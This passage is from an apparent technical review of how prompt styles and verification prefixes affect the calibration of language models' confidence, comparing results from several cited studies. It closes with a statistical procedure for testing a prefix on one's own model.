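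### Four prompt styles on factual questions

*Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) compares four prompt styles on 12 open-weight models and four sets of factual questions. The zero-shot prompt asked for an answer, the verbalized prompt also asked for a probability, the chain-of-thought prompt asked for reasoning, and the few-shot prompt included worked examples. None asked the model to verify its answer. The paper measures stated confidence only with the verbalized prompt, so it compares the styles using token probability and separate models trained to predict whether an answer is right.

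The few-shot prompt scored best most often, but that count includes the separately trained models. For token probability alone, the results depend on the measure. The table averages the five larger models on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. AUC here is the measure Tian and colleagues used, not AUROC.

| Prompt | ECE (× 100) | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
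| Verbalized | 43.5 | 0.421 | 0.703 |
| Zero-shot | 42.2 | 0.404 | 0.711 |
| Chain-of-thought | 38.3 | 0.396 | 0.630 |
| Few-shot | 26.6 | 0.320 | 0.595 |

The two prompts with the best ECE had the worst AUC. Worked examples brought confidence closer to accuracy on average, but made the confidence scores less useful for choosing which answers to trust.

Rescaling achieved much of the same improvement without lowering AUC. For Gemma 2 27B, Platt scaling reduced the zero-shot prompt's ECE from 44.7 to 27.6 and its Brier score from 0.419 to 0.288. The unscaled few-shot prompt had a lower ECE, 23.5, but a worse Brier score, 0.308. Scaling left the zero-shot AUC at 0.713, compared with 0.584 for the few-shot prompt.

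The paper defines ECE with squared gaps, but several of its ECE values exceed the corresponding Brier scores, which is impossible under that definition. The values probably use unsquared gaps, like the other ECE values given so far.

### Five prompt styles on causal questions

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open-weight models whether one thing directly causes another. The questions came from six published causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For example, if viral exposure leads to infection and infection leads to a positive test, the correct answer to whether exposure directly causes a positive test is "no", because the effect is indirect.

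Of the five prompts, the first gave only the names of the two variables, the second added definitions, the third added definitions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the fourth gave worked examples, and the fifth combined examples with reasoning. No style was best across models and graphs. Prompts often changed how readily a model said "yes" more than how well it judged. With definitions alone, Llama 3.3 70B found an average of 16% of the true arrows, and 30% of the arrows it proposed were correct. When the prompt also asked for reasoning, it found 84%, but only 20% of the arrows it proposed were correct. The same change barely affected Gemma 4 31B, which found 84% of the true arrows without reasoning and 82% with it.

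For a smaller Gemma model, the chain-of-thought prompt lowered the ECE of stated confidence on three of the graphs but did not consistently improve AUROC. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a prompt can bring confidence closer to overall accuracy without making it more informative about individual answers.

However, the improvement may not come from reasoning. The prompts without reasoning asked for the model's confidence "that A directly causes B", so a model that answers "no" should give a low number, but the researchers scored that number as confidence in the "no". This is the same kind of mismatch as in KalshiBench, and it probably explains why the average AUROC for stated confidence was below chance, at 0.36 for the smaller models and 0.45 for the larger ones. The chain-of-thought template asked only for "Confidence", which a model could more easily read as confidence in its own answer.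 The template also put the answer and confidence before the reasoning, although its instruction said to think first.

Agreement among the five prompts was more informative than confidence under any one of them. For the larger models, the share of prompts that gave the same answer had an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.58 for token probability. Kumar and colleagues found no significant differences between the measures after correction, but with only six graphs and six comparisons, their test could not have found any. Even a measure that outperformed another on every graph would have a corrected p-value of 0.1875, the lowest value they report.

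### Rewording the request for an answer

Small changes in wording are a baseline for judging the effect of a prefix. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They kept only the cases where the answer's meaning stayed the same. In those cases, stated confidence varied with a standard deviation of about 1 point on science questions and 2 points on PopQA.

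A prefix that moves stated confidence by a point or two may therefore have no more effect than a harmless rewording. For example, SteerConf's "cautious" prompt lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by only 0.8 points on average.

Stated confidence that holds steady across prompt wordings isn't necessarily a good sign, because it may be steady mainly from being insensitive to almost everything, including the answer. When Xia, Ulmer and colleagues sampled ten answers to the same question, stated confidence barely changed even between answers with different meanings. The average difference, beyond the variation among equivalent answers, was 3 points on the science questions and 7 on PopQA, compared with 18 and 25 points for P(True).

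They also simulated confidence scores that depended only on how hard each question was, not on the answer. These scores achieved an AUROC of 0.83 and a nearly perfect ECE. A model can therefore get a good AUROC by recognizing hard questions, without checking its answers.

### What predicts the direction of an effect

Overconfidence under the baseline prompt is the best-supported predictor of whether a prefix that lowers confidence will improve calibration. The arithmetic for uniform reductions in confidence and the results for SteerConf and Top-K prompting support this. But baseline overconfidence doesn't show whether a prefix will fix wrong answers or improve discrimination.

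Question difficulty has a well-established effect on overconfidence. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that, across models, prompts and question sets, the expected calibration error (ECE) of both token probability and stated confidence fell as accuracy rose. Difficulty might also change the effect of a prefix in ways unrelated to overconfidence, but this is conjecture, because none of these experiments compared easy and hard questions on which a model was equally overconfident.

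The experiments on reasoning models showed that the value of longer thinking depends on whether a question requires recall or reasoning. Verification prefixes plausibly follow the same pattern, but this has not been established. Verification-First prompting helped more with math than with science, but Fact-and-Reflection prompting gave Llama 3.1 8B its best calibration gain on trivia.

Several experiments showed that an instruction to reason adds little accuracy in models that reason without being asked. These models may also gain little from an instruction to verify, but that is still conjecture. In Wilson's test, the optimized prompts helped one reasoning model, o4-mini, but not another, DeepSeek-R1, so knowing that a model reasons isn't enough to predict whether such prompts will help it.

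### How to test a prefix

Because results carry over so poorly, anyone who plans to use a prefix should test it on their own model and questions. The test needs several hundred questions with known answers, similar in difficulty to those the prefix is meant for. The model answers each question in a new conversation for each of three conditions: the baseline prompt alone, with the prefix, and with a neutral prefix of equal length. If the prefix makes the model write much more, a plain request for step-by-step reasoning is a useful fourth condition, since it outperformed Fact-and-Reflection prompting in the REHEARSE experiments.

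The prompt should explicitly define confidence as the chance that the model's own answer is correct. For each condition, the tester records accuracy, average confidence, Brier score, AUROC and the number of refusals. The tester should treat refusals the same way in every condition, such as by counting them as random guesses.

Comparing the two answers to each question is more precise than comparing two overall averages. For question *i*, the difference in Brier score is

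$$d_i = (p_i^{\text{prefix}} - y_i^{\text{prefix}})^2 - (p_i^{\text{base}} - y_i^{\text{base}})^2$$

where *p* and *y* are the confidence and the outcome, as in the Brier score. With *n* questions, the 95% interval for the average difference is approximately

$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *s*₍d₎ is the standard deviation of the differences. For the Metacognition prompt in the forecasting study, it was about 0.10. At that level, 100 questions give an interval of ±0.02, too wide to detect most of the effects in that study, and about 400 give ±0.01. Factual questions may need more, because an answer that changes from wrong to right at high confidence produces a large difference.

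The difference in accuracy between two conditions depends only on the questions answered correctly under one and incorrectly under the other. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, a prefix corrects 40 wrong answers and spoils 25 right ones. Accuracy rises by 3 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 6.1, so the prefix might have no effect.

AUROC can't be calculated for a single question, so its confidence interval requires a bootstrap. The tester draws *n* questions at random, allowing repeats, and keeps each question's results from all conditions together. The tester then calculates the difference in AUROC between conditions, repeats the process a few thousand times, and uses the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. If several models answered the same questions, all their answers to a question should stay together in each draw.

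Someone who tries several prefixes must also correct for the number of attempts. With *m* prefixes, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *k* for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The *k* prefixes with the smallest p-values count as significant. Testing the best-performing prefix on new questions is a good further check, preferably with its answers scored against real outcomes.

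Finally, the prefix should beat a simple rescaling of the baseline's confidence. Platt scaling turns each confidence *c* into

$$c' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+b)}}$$

The tester chooses *a* and *b* to minimize the Brier score on half of the questions, then applies them to the other half. Rescaling doesn't change AUROC as long as *a* is positive. In the earlier example of 100 questions, rescaling the baseline would do slightly better than the prefix that lowered every confidence, but it could not match the prefix that lowered confidence only in the wrong answers.

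A fair comparison rescales the confidences given with and without the prefix. If the Brier score is still better with the prefix, then the prefix has corrected answers or made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the advantage disappears, the prefix mainly raised or lowered confidence overall, which rescaling can do without a longer prompt.
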